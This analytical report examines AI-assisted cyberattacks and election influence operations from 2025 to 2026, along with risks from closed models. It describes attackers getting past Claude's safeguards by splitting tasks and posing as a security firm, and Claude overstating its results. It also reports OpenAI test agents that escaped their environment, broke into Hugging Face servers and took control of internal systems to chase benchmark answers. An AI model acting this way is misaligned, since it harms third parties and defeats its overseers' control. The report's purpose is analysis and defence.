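Researchers paid all the British participants. A real campaign has to find people, get their attention and keep it, which may be the hardest part. Participants in the *Science* study could have stopped after two exchanges without losing their fee, yet they averaged seven. This suggests that people may be fairly willing to continue once they have started, although these participants had already signed up for a survey. In the *Nature* experiments, people also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects may not carry over to real politics.

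The effect of persuasion on an election depends heavily on how many people it reaches. Suppose a country has five million voters and a covert group gets 1% of them, or 50,000 people, to complete a conversation just before the election. If one in 25 of those people switches from one candidate to the other, the 2,000 switches move the margin by 4,000 votes, or 0.08 percentage points, which would decide only an extremely close election.

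The experiments do not establish what it costs to persuade a voter, but the same example shows which costs matter. If each conversation costs $0.10 in computing and $3 to find a willing participant, each changed vote costs $77.50. Free computing would lower this only to $75, while halving the cost of finding participants would lower it to $40. A model three quarters as persuasive would raise it to about $103. An attacker therefore gains more from a cheap way to reach voters than from a slightly better model.

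Each of these experiments also paired one persuader with one person. An influence operation might instead use many automated accounts that agree with one another, to make an unpopular opinion look common. In the *Science* study, models that told people others shared the view were no more persuasive than models given the basic instruction. But being told that an opinion is popular is different from seeing hundreds of apparently independent people express it, and experiments with a single chatbot cannot measure the effect of seeing that apparent agreement.

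## Recorded cyberattacks on infrastructure and other targets

Since mid-2025, companies and governments have published a few detailed cases in which attackers used AI. When investigators could name the model, it was usually closed.

### The intrusion at Monterrey's water utility

In January 2026, someone hacked the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey metropolitan area in Mexico, as part of a campaign against Mexican government bodies that ran from December 2025 to February 2026. Gambit Security recovered a large collection of material from the campaign, and Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, helped analyse the part about the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 of the recovered files, most of them malicious scripts written by AI.

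The attacker used two closed models. Anthropic's Claude planned the intrusion, wrote the tools and revised them according to what worked. OpenAI's GPT models processed the stolen data and wrote up the results in Spanish. Nobody has publicly identified the attacker, whose activity did not match that of any group Dragos already tracked.

After getting into the utility's office network, the attacker told Claude to survey it. Claude found a server that connected the office computers to the utility's operational technology. Although the attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment and had not mentioned it to Claude, the model identified the server's purpose and rated it a valuable target. It then read the manufacturer's documentation and chose the server's login page, which required a single password, as a promising way in.

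Claude put together lists of likely passwords and used them in automated login attempts, all of which failed. Dragos found no further evidence that the attacker had reached the operational technology, so the damage at the utility was confined to its office systems.

None of the techniques were new. All 49 components of Claude's main tool, a 17,000-line program, were based on publicly known methods. AI mainly saved time. Dragos estimates that it reduced days or weeks of programming to hours. AI also supplied knowledge of industrial systems that the attacker apparently lacked.

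That second kind of help could increase the number of attacks more than their quality. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* points out that far more attackers know how to break into office networks than into industrial ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 intruders a year get into utilities' office networks and 20 of them try to go on to the industrial equipment. If one attempt in 100 works, one attack succeeds every five years. If AI leads 200 intruders to try, two attacks a year would succeed at the same rate, although the newcomers would probably fail more often than the specialists.

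Dragos reports that current models give attackers no new abilities specific to industrial systems, and that it has not seen AI disrupt infrastructure by itself. Its advice that firewalls and passwords are no longer enough is less restrained, and it suits the company's business of selling monitoring for industrial networks.

An attacker could probably get similar help from an open-weight model today, because by June 2026 GLM-5.2 had roughly caught up with the previous winter's Claude models. Someone repeating the Monterrey intrusion might therefore not need an account with Anthropic or OpenAI.

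The wider campaign did much more damage through theft. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* reports that the attackers took 195 million identities and 15.5 million vehicle records. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the identities must include duplicates or people who have died or live abroad. Gambit counted nine government agencies among the victims, while Dragos counted 11 government organisations. Accounts also differ on whether one person or a small group was responsible.

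Related attacks continued after February. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tracked a campaign that lasted into June 2026 and whose targets included water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador. The attackers used commercial AI models to get past technical problems, and they struggled at first to extract the data they wanted. Some of the evidence for AI use is indirect, such as long series of numbered scripts that each fix mistakes in the previous one.

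### Attacks on American water systems and the warning about Siemens controllers

A larger wave of attacks hit US water systems in the summer of 2026. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), published on July 30, reported incidents at utilities in at least seven states since July 27. The attackers reached controllers connected directly to the internet and changed their passwords and network addresses, which left operators unable to monitor or control some equipment. Some utilities lost water pressure, and there was some flooding.

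The count rose in August, when the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reported malicious activity in July against more than 100 exposed water systems in at least 12 states, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*. CISA said some communities received boil-water notices and some utilities had to run equipment by hand for long periods, but it did not consider any of the disruption significant.

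The July attacks were also more extensive than officials first reported. NPR's *Hacks on water facilities more widespread than previously thought, new research finds* (2026) reports that Dragos found a second wave that month, which affected several industries. Together, the two waves hit thousands of devices in more than two dozen countries. In the second wave, the attackers changed machinery settings without locking the operators out, which made the attack harder to notice. Dragos called the malware unsophisticated, and one of its managers told NPR that disruption on this scale now depends on how exposed the targets are rather than on the attackers' skill.

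These are the most serious physical effects in the recent record, but no public evidence shows that AI caused them. The FBI attributes nothing to AI in its notice, and neither the authorities nor Dragos have linked a particular model to the attacks. Attackers don't need much help to disrupt controllers that anyone can reach over the internet, some of which have no password set.

The evidence of AI use comes from a separate advisory by five US federal bodies, including the signals intelligence agency NSA, which announced it on August 19 (NSA, 2026). *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) describes attackers who use AI-generated scripts, disguised as ordinary monitoring tools, to study and gain access to Siemens controllers. The targets include factories, energy companies and water utilities.

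The advisory does not name the attackers or the model, and its main text does not explain how the agencies know that AI wrote the scripts. The agencies think the attackers are probably testing their methods and preparing to disrupt equipment later, and they report no physical damage from this activity. NSA considers AI a significant help to attackers because it greatly reduces the time and expertise needed to write working attack scripts for industrial equipment.

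News coverage has sometimes treated the two episodes as one. Sabin (2026), in *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*, wrote that the AI-generated script targeted a device that was key to the attacks on water systems. But as of July 30, the FBI had seen the lockouts only on controllers made by Rockwell Automation, a different manufacturer. The same people may be behind both episodes, but the published evidence does not show that AI contributed to the lost pressure or the flooding.

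The US government has not formally blamed anyone for the July attacks, though most experts suspect Iran. In April, the US Environmental Protection Agency and other agencies blamed Iranian-affiliated attackers for an earlier series of attacks on water systems (EPA, 2026). ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) summarises Unit 42's research on one Iran-linked group, which spent 18 months assembling servers loaded with legitimate engineering software. The group connected to exposed controllers as an engineer would. Siemens found no previously unknown flaws in its products, so the group did not need an AI model that could discover such flaws.

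A British power plant also shut down for four days around the time the American attacks began. Sabin cites a report in *The Telegraph* that blamed Iran-backed hackers. The wider electricity supply was unaffected, and nobody has said publicly which devices the attackers reached or whether they used AI.

### Espionage and extortion with Claude in 2025

Anthropic disclosed the best-known state-linked case in November 2025. The company had detected the campaign in mid-September and attributed it with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attacks succeeded in a few cases.

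The attackers got around Claude's safeguards by dividing the work into tasks that looked harmless and by claiming to be a security firm testing its clients' defences. Claude then searched for weaknesses, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted stolen data. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people made only four to six important decisions in each operation. But Claude sometimes exaggerated its results, reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its output.

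The 80% to 90% estimate is hard to verify. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) notes that independent researchers disputed the disclosure because Anthropic published none of the technical traces that would let others look for the same attackers. Only Anthropic's monitoring detected the campaign. The Mexican case is better documented because investigators recovered the attacker's files.

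In August 2025, Anthropic reported that one attacker had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The attacker threatened to publish the data unless the victims paid, and some demands exceeded $500,000. The attacker also used Claude to help decide which data to steal and how much to demand. The attacker did not use ransomware to lock the victims' computers, and Anthropic did not report any physical harm to patients.

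### Attacks with open-weight models

The clearest state-linked case involving an open-weight model also dates from 2025. That July, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, found malware in emails sent to government bodies. It named the malware LAMEHUG and linked it with moderate confidence to APT28, a group that Western governments identify as part of Russian military intelligence.

Once installed, the malware sent prompts to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The model returned commands to collect information about the computer and copy documents, and the malware ran them. A competent programmer could have written these commands into the malware in advance. Generating them during the attack may have made the malware harder for antivirus software to recognise, but it added little to what the attackers could do.

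The malware accessed Qwen through Hugging Face, which hosts models and also offers them for download. Because the attackers did not run the model on their own computers, they gave up the privacy of doing so, and Hugging Face could have blocked the accounts involved.

Some attackers use both kinds of model in the same operation. In January and February 2026, Russian-speaking criminals broke into more than 600 Fortinet firewalls in over 55 countries. Amazon's security team reported that the attackers relied on weak passwords and exposed login pages rather than software flaws, and moved on when they met better-defended networks. They also targeted backup systems, a common step before a ransomware attack. The security blog Cyber and Ramen examined a server that the attackers had left exposed and found signs that they had used both Claude and DeepSeek. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, but Amazon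 described the tools as commercial AI services, so the attackers probably did not run the models themselves.

So far, ransomware built on an open-weight model has attracted more attention as a demonstration than in real attacks. In August 2025, the security company ESET announced that it had discovered PromptLock, ransomware that used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to write its malicious scripts. Researchers at New York University had built it as a prototype to study the threat. PromptLock shows that ransomware can use a model that no company monitors, but it is not evidence that criminals have done so.

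The table includes the US water attacks for comparison, although no public evidence connects them with AI.

| Case | Attacker | Model | What AI did | Known damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian government, July 2025 | Probably Russian military intelligence | Qwen, open-weight, hosted online | Wrote commands to find and copy files | Extent of theft not public |
| Extortion of 17 organisations, 2025 | Criminal | Claude, closed | Helped steal data and set demands | Stolen data, some of it from healthcare providers |
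| About 30 organisations, September 2025 | Chinese state-sponsored group, according to Anthropic | Claude, closed | Most of the technical work | A few successful intrusions |
| Mexican government and Monterrey's water utility, December 2025 to February 2026 | Unknown | Claude and GPT, closed | Planned attacks, wrote tools, sorted data | Mass theft of records; no known breach of water controls |
| Fortinet firewalls, early 2026 | Russian-speaking criminals | Claude, closed, and DeepSeek, open-weight | Planning and tools | More than 600 devices breached |
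| Latin American campaign, up to June 2026 | Unknown | Commercial models | Wrote scripts to solve problems | Stolen data |
| US water systems, July 2026 | Not officially attributed | None identified | No known role | Lost pressure, flooding, boil-water notices |
| Siemens controllers, reported August 2026 | Not named | Not identified | Wrote attack scripts | None reported |

### Why the record cannot show which kind of model people misuse more

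The number of recorded cases involving open-weight and closed models depends heavily on how investigators learn about them. Anthropic found the Chinese espionage campaign and the 2025 extortion in its own records. A privately run open-weight model leaves no such records, so outsiders can identify it only if the attackers leave their files exposed or the malware contains a reference to the model.

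An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose attackers use closed models in 100 attacks and privately run open-weight models in another 100. The developers of the closed models detect and publish 30 of the attacks that used them. Outside investigators identify the model in 2% of all the remaining attacks. The public record would then contain about 31 cases with closed models and two with open-weight models, even though attackers used both equally often. With 1,000 open-weight attacks, the record would still contain only 20 of them.

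Investigators can sometimes recognise AI-written code without knowing which model wrote it, as with the Siemens scripts. The model in such cases may be open-weight or closed. Counting only cases with a named model leaves these out, and a privately run model is more likely to go unidentified.

Unrecorded attacks with open-weight models may still be uncommon despite this bias. Closed developers also miss some misuse, and they choose which cases to publish. The Mexican campaign lasted about two and a half months, and the detailed public evidence came from the attacker's files rather than from Anthropic or OpenAI. Many criminals may prefer closed models because they work better and need no setup. But Check Point Research reproduced a list of recommended AI assistants without restrictions or monitoring, which suggests that at least some users want to avoid being watched.

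The record also over-represents careless attackers. Unit 42 learned much of what it knows about the Latin American campaigns from servers the attackers had failed to secure. A skilled intelligence service would be less likely to make that mistake and more likely to have the computers and staff to run an open-weight model privately. Outsiders are therefore least likely to catch such services, which also gain the most from that privacy.

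Published cases show, at least, that criminals and state-linked groups have used closed models for most stages of an intrusion, and that a group probably working for Russia has put an open-weight model into live malware. They cannot show what share of attacks involves each kind of model, and a ratio calculated from the table would mostly reflect who was able to detect the models' use.

### Why physical damage has been rare

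AI has helped attackers steal data far more often than it has helped them damage equipment. One reason is that industrial controls often have an extra layer of protection. At the Monterrey utility, a single login page stopped an attacker who had already taken over much of the office network. The attacker might have got past it if the utility had kept a default password, because the lists Claude tried included default passwords.

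Attackers may also know too little about a plant to cause planned damage. The attackers in July's second wave tried to switch off alarms and push machinery to its limits, but Dragos told NPR that they had little understanding of the processes involved. Current models do not reliably supply this knowledge. Dragos' *ZionSiphon* analyses malware aimed at Israeli desalination plants, which its makers had apparently tried to write with a language model. The code was broken and showed almost no knowledge of desalination, and Dragos concluded that it would not have caused significant harm. In Forescout's laboratory test on controllers, a model also needed an expert's guidance.

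Utilities can also limit the consequences of a successful attack. During the July attacks, some switched to manual operation, and some, including the town of Braham in Minnesota, had to use a backup supply or advise residents to boil their water. The FBI found that how much an attack disrupted a utility depended partly on whether it could run its equipment by hand. A small utility with few staff may struggle to do this if an attack lasts for weeks or hits many sites at once.

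Many attackers do not want to cause physical damage. Criminals can make money from stolen data, and spies usually want to remain unnoticed. A state may want the ability to cause damage but save it for a war or a crisis, which would fit the American agencies' view that the activity around Siemens controllers is preparation. In that case, the lack of damage so far would be weak evidence of what would happen if the state's intentions changed.

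These barriers protect some places much better than others. WaterISAC, the water industry's body for sharing security information, judges in *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* that attacks using AI are not yet autonomous or highly sophisticated, but that AI already makes common weaknesses easier and faster to exploit. An attacker hardly needs AI to cause a brief outage where a controller is open to the internet. AI could make more difference at better-protected sites, or in helping an attacker change settings to cause lasting damage before anyone notices.

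The record is also too short to rule out serious attacks. It covers about 18 months, and no public case in that time firmly links AI to physical damage to infrastructure. If such attacks happened independently at an average of two a year, and investigators recognised every one, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in 18 months.

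## Recorded use of AI in election interference

Influence operations are covert, coordinated efforts to shift public opinion or voting. They leave more public evidence than hacking does because their operators have to publish what they make, so outsiders can study it and sometimes work out which model produced it. A propaganda network is probably the clearest public example of state-backed operators running an open-weight model on their own servers.

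### CopyCop and its private language models

CopyCop, also known as Storm-1516, is a Russian network of fake news sites. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) concludes that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs the sites with support from a Moscow research centre and the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. According to the *Washington Post* and the US Treasury, the GRU pays for the servers that run his language models.

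The models are probably versions of Meta's Llama 3 altered so that they no longer refuse requests. The evidence for this is indirect. Some articles still contained the model's remarks about its instructions, including one that gave January 2023 as the model's knowledge cutoff. A website linked to Dougan had a login page for privately hosted models, and in a French television interview he showed a script for running one.

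Dougan gave a political reason for avoiding commercial services. At a meeting in Moscow in January 2025, he complained that there were "no very good models for AI to amplify Russian news" and called for models without a Western bias. He had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to use in fine-tuning. Running the model privately also meant that no AI company could close his account.

Recorded Future counted more than 300 CopyCop websites set up between January and mid-September 2025. At least 141 posed as French news outlets, and 94 targeted Germany's federal election in February. The network also published in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili for the first time, and it attacked the governments of Moldova and Armenia before their parliamentary elections.

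Much of this output was ordinary news rewritten by a model, which made the sites look like real outlets until the operators needed them. Of 35 new sites aimed at Americans, 29 published only this filler, and the other six had carried CopyCop's own stories or been mentioned on social media. The planted stories relied on forged documents, deepfakes and fake whistleblowers, and the research centre's staff probably prepared most of them. Recorded Future's earlier analysis, *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders*, found that the network's new AI-written articles had spread little or not at all on social media by June 2024.

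Recorded Future rated CopyCop's stories on the six-level Breakout Scale, which measures how far a story travels from where it began. At level three, a story has spread among several communities on several platforms. At level four, the mainstream press has picked it up, and at level five, celebrities or other prominent people repeat it. CopyCop's stories regularly reached levels three and four and had reached five before. These ratings describe its successful stories rather than its typical article, and Recorded Future published no estimate of how many people CopyCop reached.

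The open-weight model therefore seems to have added little to CopyCop's reach. A closed model could have rewritten news articles at least as well, and copying them would have required no AI. Recorded Future thinks the alterations probably made the model less reliable, which would explain the remarks left in the text. Better open-weight models have come out since, so operators can now avoid such mistakes more easily, and investigators will lose a useful clue.

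### Operation Overload and its image generator

Another pro-Russian campaign, Operation Overload, sends fabricated material to journalists and fact-checkers, which wastes their time and may lead them to publicise the claims. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload*, written with the research group Reset Tech, recorded more than 700 emails and nearly 600 different pieces of false content after September 2024. The campaign also posted on Telegram, X, Bluesky and TikTok.

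WIRED's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* reports that researchers traced some of the campaign's images to the image generator Flux AI. Flux's developer, Black Forest Labs, publishes the weights of some versions and sells access to other versions, so knowing the generator does not show whether the operators ran it themselves. The operators appeared to use only publicly available tools.

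The results were mostly poor. ISD, a research institute that studies disinformation, described the campaign's influence as "underwhelming". But Recorded Future (2025) reported in February that one video attacking the US foreign aid agency had spread widely, and thought others might do the same.

One success can justify many failures when each attempt takes little money or effort. As an invented example, suppose each fake has a 1 in 500 chance of spreading widely. A campaign that makes 100 fakes has an 18% chance of at least one success, and a campaign that makes 600 has a 70% chance. AI can help a campaign by letting it make more fakes, even if they are no better than those made by hand.

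### Operations that OpenAI shut down

OpenAI has published the most detailed accounts of influence operations that used a closed model. Its *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) described a Russian operation and an Iranian one that used ChatGPT.

The Russian operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The operators claimed to have impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Peruvian newspaper confirmed that one such event took place. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring Bandera's supporters from entering the country.

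OpenAI considered this the widest-reaching operation it had found, because a politician had responded publicly. AI-generated fakes made up a minority of the work. The operators also ran a fake research centre. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the centre hired Latin Americans who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. These employees, not a model, seem to have produced much of what the centre published. Some of the operation's activity appeared to target domestic politics in Argentina and Bolivia.

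AI contributed more to the Iranian operation. Its operators invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles, mostly about the war between the United States and Iran, with some about American politics. The Middle East Monitor, a British outlet, published at least 21 of them. Daily Kos, another of the outlets, has a section where anyone can post without editorial review, so the total overstates how often the operators fooled an editor. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to write such convincing English.

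OpenAI found that campaigns that placed stories in established media seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts. Its earlier cases were consistent with this. None of five operations it disclosed in May 2024 scored above two on the Breakout Scale, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). OpenAI's investigator Ben Nimmo said that AI could increase output and improve translations but did not solve the problem of distribution (Michigan Public, 2024). OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake Russian institute that also had a fairly small audience.

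Closing an account does not always end an operation. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian group that returned after an earlier ban, with content aimed at Africa and the United Kingdom, and also used other companies' tools to make videos. For the Russian operation in Latin America, OpenAI could compare the group's internal reports with public evidence, and it found that the operators had taken credit for events they did not cause. Nobody could make the same check on CopyCop, which used private servers, so the two sets of cases are hard to compare.

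### Counts of election deepfakes

Deepfakes are AI-generated images, recordings or videos that imitate real people or events. In late 2024, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University examined 78 cases of AI-made content from that year's elections, which the magazine *WIRED* had collected, and found no intention to deceive in 39 of them. Some deepfakes are openly artificial, such as an Indonesian party's video in which the former dictator Suharto, who died in 2008, endorsed its candidates (NPR, 2024).

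Kapoor and Narayanan judged that the deceptive cases could have been reproduced cheaply without AI, for example with editing software, a misleading caption or an actor. They also cited a count of misinformation about the US election in which fakes made without AI were seven times as common as AI-generated ones. Their judgement applies to 2024, and people who could have made a fake by hand might not have done so. The judgement still suggests that the marginal risk of any one deepfake was low that year.

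The Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, found almost no evidence that AI had affected the European elections it examined, according to VICE. Precautions may have helped limit AI's effect in the United States, where PolitiFact noted that sixteen states had passed laws on the use of AI in elections and campaigns.

### The US midterms of November 2026

The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political adverts, estimated that American campaigns' spending on adverts made or enhanced with AI rose from $50,000 in 2024 to more than $137 million by late October 2026 (Shuham, 2026, *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*). *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that the total later reached $187 million and that groups affiliated with the Republican Party placed 90% of the adverts.

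The Wesleyan researchers had found more than 220 such adverts by mid-October, most of which did not tell voters they contained AI-generated material, according to Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026). The October spending averages roughly $600,000 per advert. This money went on showing the adverts to voters, so even free image and video generation would have saved the campaigns little.

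These were mostly adverts from domestic campaigns and their allies, who had no need to hide from an AI company. Closed services also produced deceptive images. The Brennan Center, a legal and policy institute at New York University, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 and again in October. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, but some still created pictures that supported false claims. An open-weight image model therefore gives a campaign less of an advantage than it would if closed services reliably refused to make such images.

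After the election, Javaid noted in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) that James Talarico, one of the most frequently deepfaked candidates, had won his Senate race in Texas. Republicans, who had relied most on AI adverts, lost heavily across the country.

### Why output and engagement are weak evidence about votes

Talarico might have won by more without the deepfakes, so his victory does not show that they had no effect. The Republican losses are also hard to interpret, because campaigns spend most where a race is close and voters had many other reasons for their choices. To test the effect convincingly, researchers could show an AI advert in randomly chosen areas and compare the votes there with those in other areas.

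View and share counts are no better as a measure. Suppose a fake video about a candidate gets two million views. Automated accounts produce half of them, and 60% of the rest come from people who cannot vote in that election, which leaves 400,000 views by voters. If each voter watched it twice, it reached 200,000 voters. If 150,000 of them already opposed the candidate, the video could turn at most 50,000 against the candidate, and most of those will probably not change their minds. These figures are hypothetical, and investigators rarely know the real ones.

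People are also more likely to share material they already agree with. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* discusses the Pratt campaign for mayor of Los Angeles, whose AI videos spread widely online, and speculates that such videos mostly please influencers who already support the candidate. This can bring in donations and national attention, but only city residents can vote for mayor.

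Operators exaggerate their results to please whoever pays them, as the Russians did in their reports. Those who expose these operations also have interests. Recorded Future sells monitoring of influence networks, so it benefits if CopyCop looks important. OpenAI benefits if people believe it catches operations before they do much damage.

### Small effects and damage to trust

The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* argues that AI content is unlikely to have strong direct effects on how people vote. Voters already see more political messages than they can absorb, and there is no obvious reason why a message should work better because AI made it. The paper acknowledges that AI content could matter more where little other information is available, and could lower the quality of political debate without changing votes.

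This second kind of harm is the main argument against judging AI interference only by whether it changed election results. A researcher told NPR after the 2024 elections about a "general polluting of the information ecosystem" in which people "just started to give up". *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reports that experts similarly fear voters will start to doubt genuine material. A politician caught on a real recording can then dismiss it as a deepfake. Chatbots are little help in settling such disputes, because most of those the Brennan Center tested could not recognise AI-generated images, sometimes even their own.

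Nobody has a good way to measure this damage, because trust in elections changes slowly and for many reasons, and there is no similar country without AI to compare with. Warnings about deepfakes may themselves make people more suspicious. The record so far supports the claim that AI has not visibly decided a national election. The evidence that AI has not harmed trust is much weaker, since few of these studies tried to measure such harm.

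Even if trust has fallen because of AI, open-weight models may account for only part of the decline. Much of the AI-generated political material that Americans saw in 2026 was paid advertising by campaigns. One researcher argued in a report by Jackson (2026) that lawmakers concerned about deceptive adverts should treat them alike, whether they use AI, Photoshop or an actor.

### Threats to the running of elections

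Someone can also interfere with an election without changing anyone's opinion. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. A false notice about where or when to vote could also keep people from voting, and misleading a few thousand people might be enough to affect a close local race. Such a notice can be forged with a word processor, but AI makes it easier to produce versions for many districts and languages.

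Well-documented cases of AI-forged notices from election offices or AI-assisted attacks on voting systems are hard to find. The tests of hacking ability are relevant because election offices use ordinary computer networks, and some offices are small and poorly defended. An attack on a voter register or results website could cause delay and suspicion even if every vote was counted correctly.

Threats against election staff are better documented. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Larry Norden of the Brennan Center said that officials increasingly face threats of violence because of misinformation and that AI is part of the cause, though he did not say how large a part. After the midterms, Open Measures' *After the Vote* found that the results had increased tension in online political communities but had not led to disruptive activity.

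Chatbots can mislead voters without anyone intending it. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes tests in which chatbots answered questions about voting times, places and eligibility correctly about 92% to 95% of the time, with lower accuracy in Spanish. In a survey, 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. If each had asked one question about how to vote, between 0.4% and 0.6% of adults would have received a wrong answer. Election officials told researchers they worried about such errors and about losing the public's trust, but many have little contact with the companies that make the models.

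The most serious recent disruption of an election happened in Romania, where the constitutional court annulled the presidential election in December 2024 amid fears of Russian interference. The annulment did not depend on proof that anyone's vote had changed, and Romanians had to vote again the following May. The public evidence mostly concerned coordinated TikTok accounts and undeclared funding, not AI.

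## Company disclosures about risks from closed models

Customers have misused closed models, as happened at Monterrey's water utility, but closed models also carry risks that don't depend on a malicious customer. Someone may steal the weights, a competitor may copy a model's abilities by training on its answers, or a model may do damage while its developer is testing it. The few companies or governments that control the most capable models also gain power over everyone else. Most of the evidence comes from the developers, who choose what to publish.

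### Theft of weights

A thief who copied a closed model's weights could run it without the developer's filters or monitoring. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Theft resembles an open-weight release to a single recipient, except that defenders get no copy and may not know that the thief has one. A state that stole a model would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

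The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recorded no publicly confirmed theft of model weights up to December 2025. However, in early 2023, someone leaked the weights of Meta's first Llama model online about a week after Meta shared it with approved researchers.

Anthropic introduced stricter protection with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, including measures to make the weights harder to steal, according to a company statement that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude 4 You*. He argued that if a company might need such security soon, it needs it already.

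An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 gives some indirect evidence about how hard it would be to steal a closed model's weights. OpenAI's own models gained administrator control of one of its research clusters, a group of linked computers. They could also read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The models attacked internal systems for six days before an alert led OpenAI to stop them. However, they started inside the company's network, whereas most thieves would have to break in first, and OpenAI's published summary does not mention any copying of weights. OpenAI has since tightened access to its weights.

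Estimates of the likelihood of theft are therefore mostly guesswork, but the chance of at least one theft rises with the number of targets. If each of five developers had an independent 5% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one theft would be about 23%.

### Copying through outputs

A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. It sends the model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers, which developers call distillation. The copy learns only what the questions cover, but the original service's monitoring and account bans don't apply to it.

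The technique works when a developer uses outputs from its own model. In January 2025, DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, most of which its R1 model had helped to produce, and made them much better at mathematics.

There is less public evidence about copying without permission. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. This kind of copying is hard to spot because a busy legitimate customer could easily reach the average of roughly 670 exchanges per account. Anthropic's count is fairly credible because the company can see its own traffic. However, it has no view of how much the exchanges improved its competitors' models, and it has a commercial interest in suggesting that they depend on its work.

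If copying contributes much, a closed service helps shorten the capability lag that is supposed to give defenders time. A developer can reduce this effect by not selling its most dangerous abilities widely. OpenAI judged that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability. It limited the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

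### The breach of Hugging Face

The best-documented harm from closed models in a laboratory is the July incident at OpenAI, which also affected the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release, could turn software flaws into exploits. It ran them without many of the safeguards in its customers' versions to measure their full ability.

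Without being told to, some of the agents, which are copies of a model that act on their own, left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, and that almost all the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Most of these agents already had the answer they needed but wrongly thought they also had to show a proper solution. The break-in did not improve their scores. Some agents declined to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

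The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained credentials for several internal services. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets but no sign that the attacker had altered the models and datasets the company offers to the public. Altering these could have spread the damage to a very large number of users. OpenAI (2026) adds that the agents used four accounts on four other services without permission.

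Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16, before it knew who was responsible. It guessed that the attacker was using either a closed model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model. OpenAI's own alert came on July 19, and the company connected it to the intrusion the next day. A team at OpenAI had noticed some of the same behaviour in late May, more than six weeks before the breach, but the people who later handled the problem did not understand its significance.

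This evidence is unusually strong for a company disclosure. The victim published first, and its account fits OpenAI's. OpenAI also had the security company CrowdStrike check its findings. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the models' behaviour and published a separate report.

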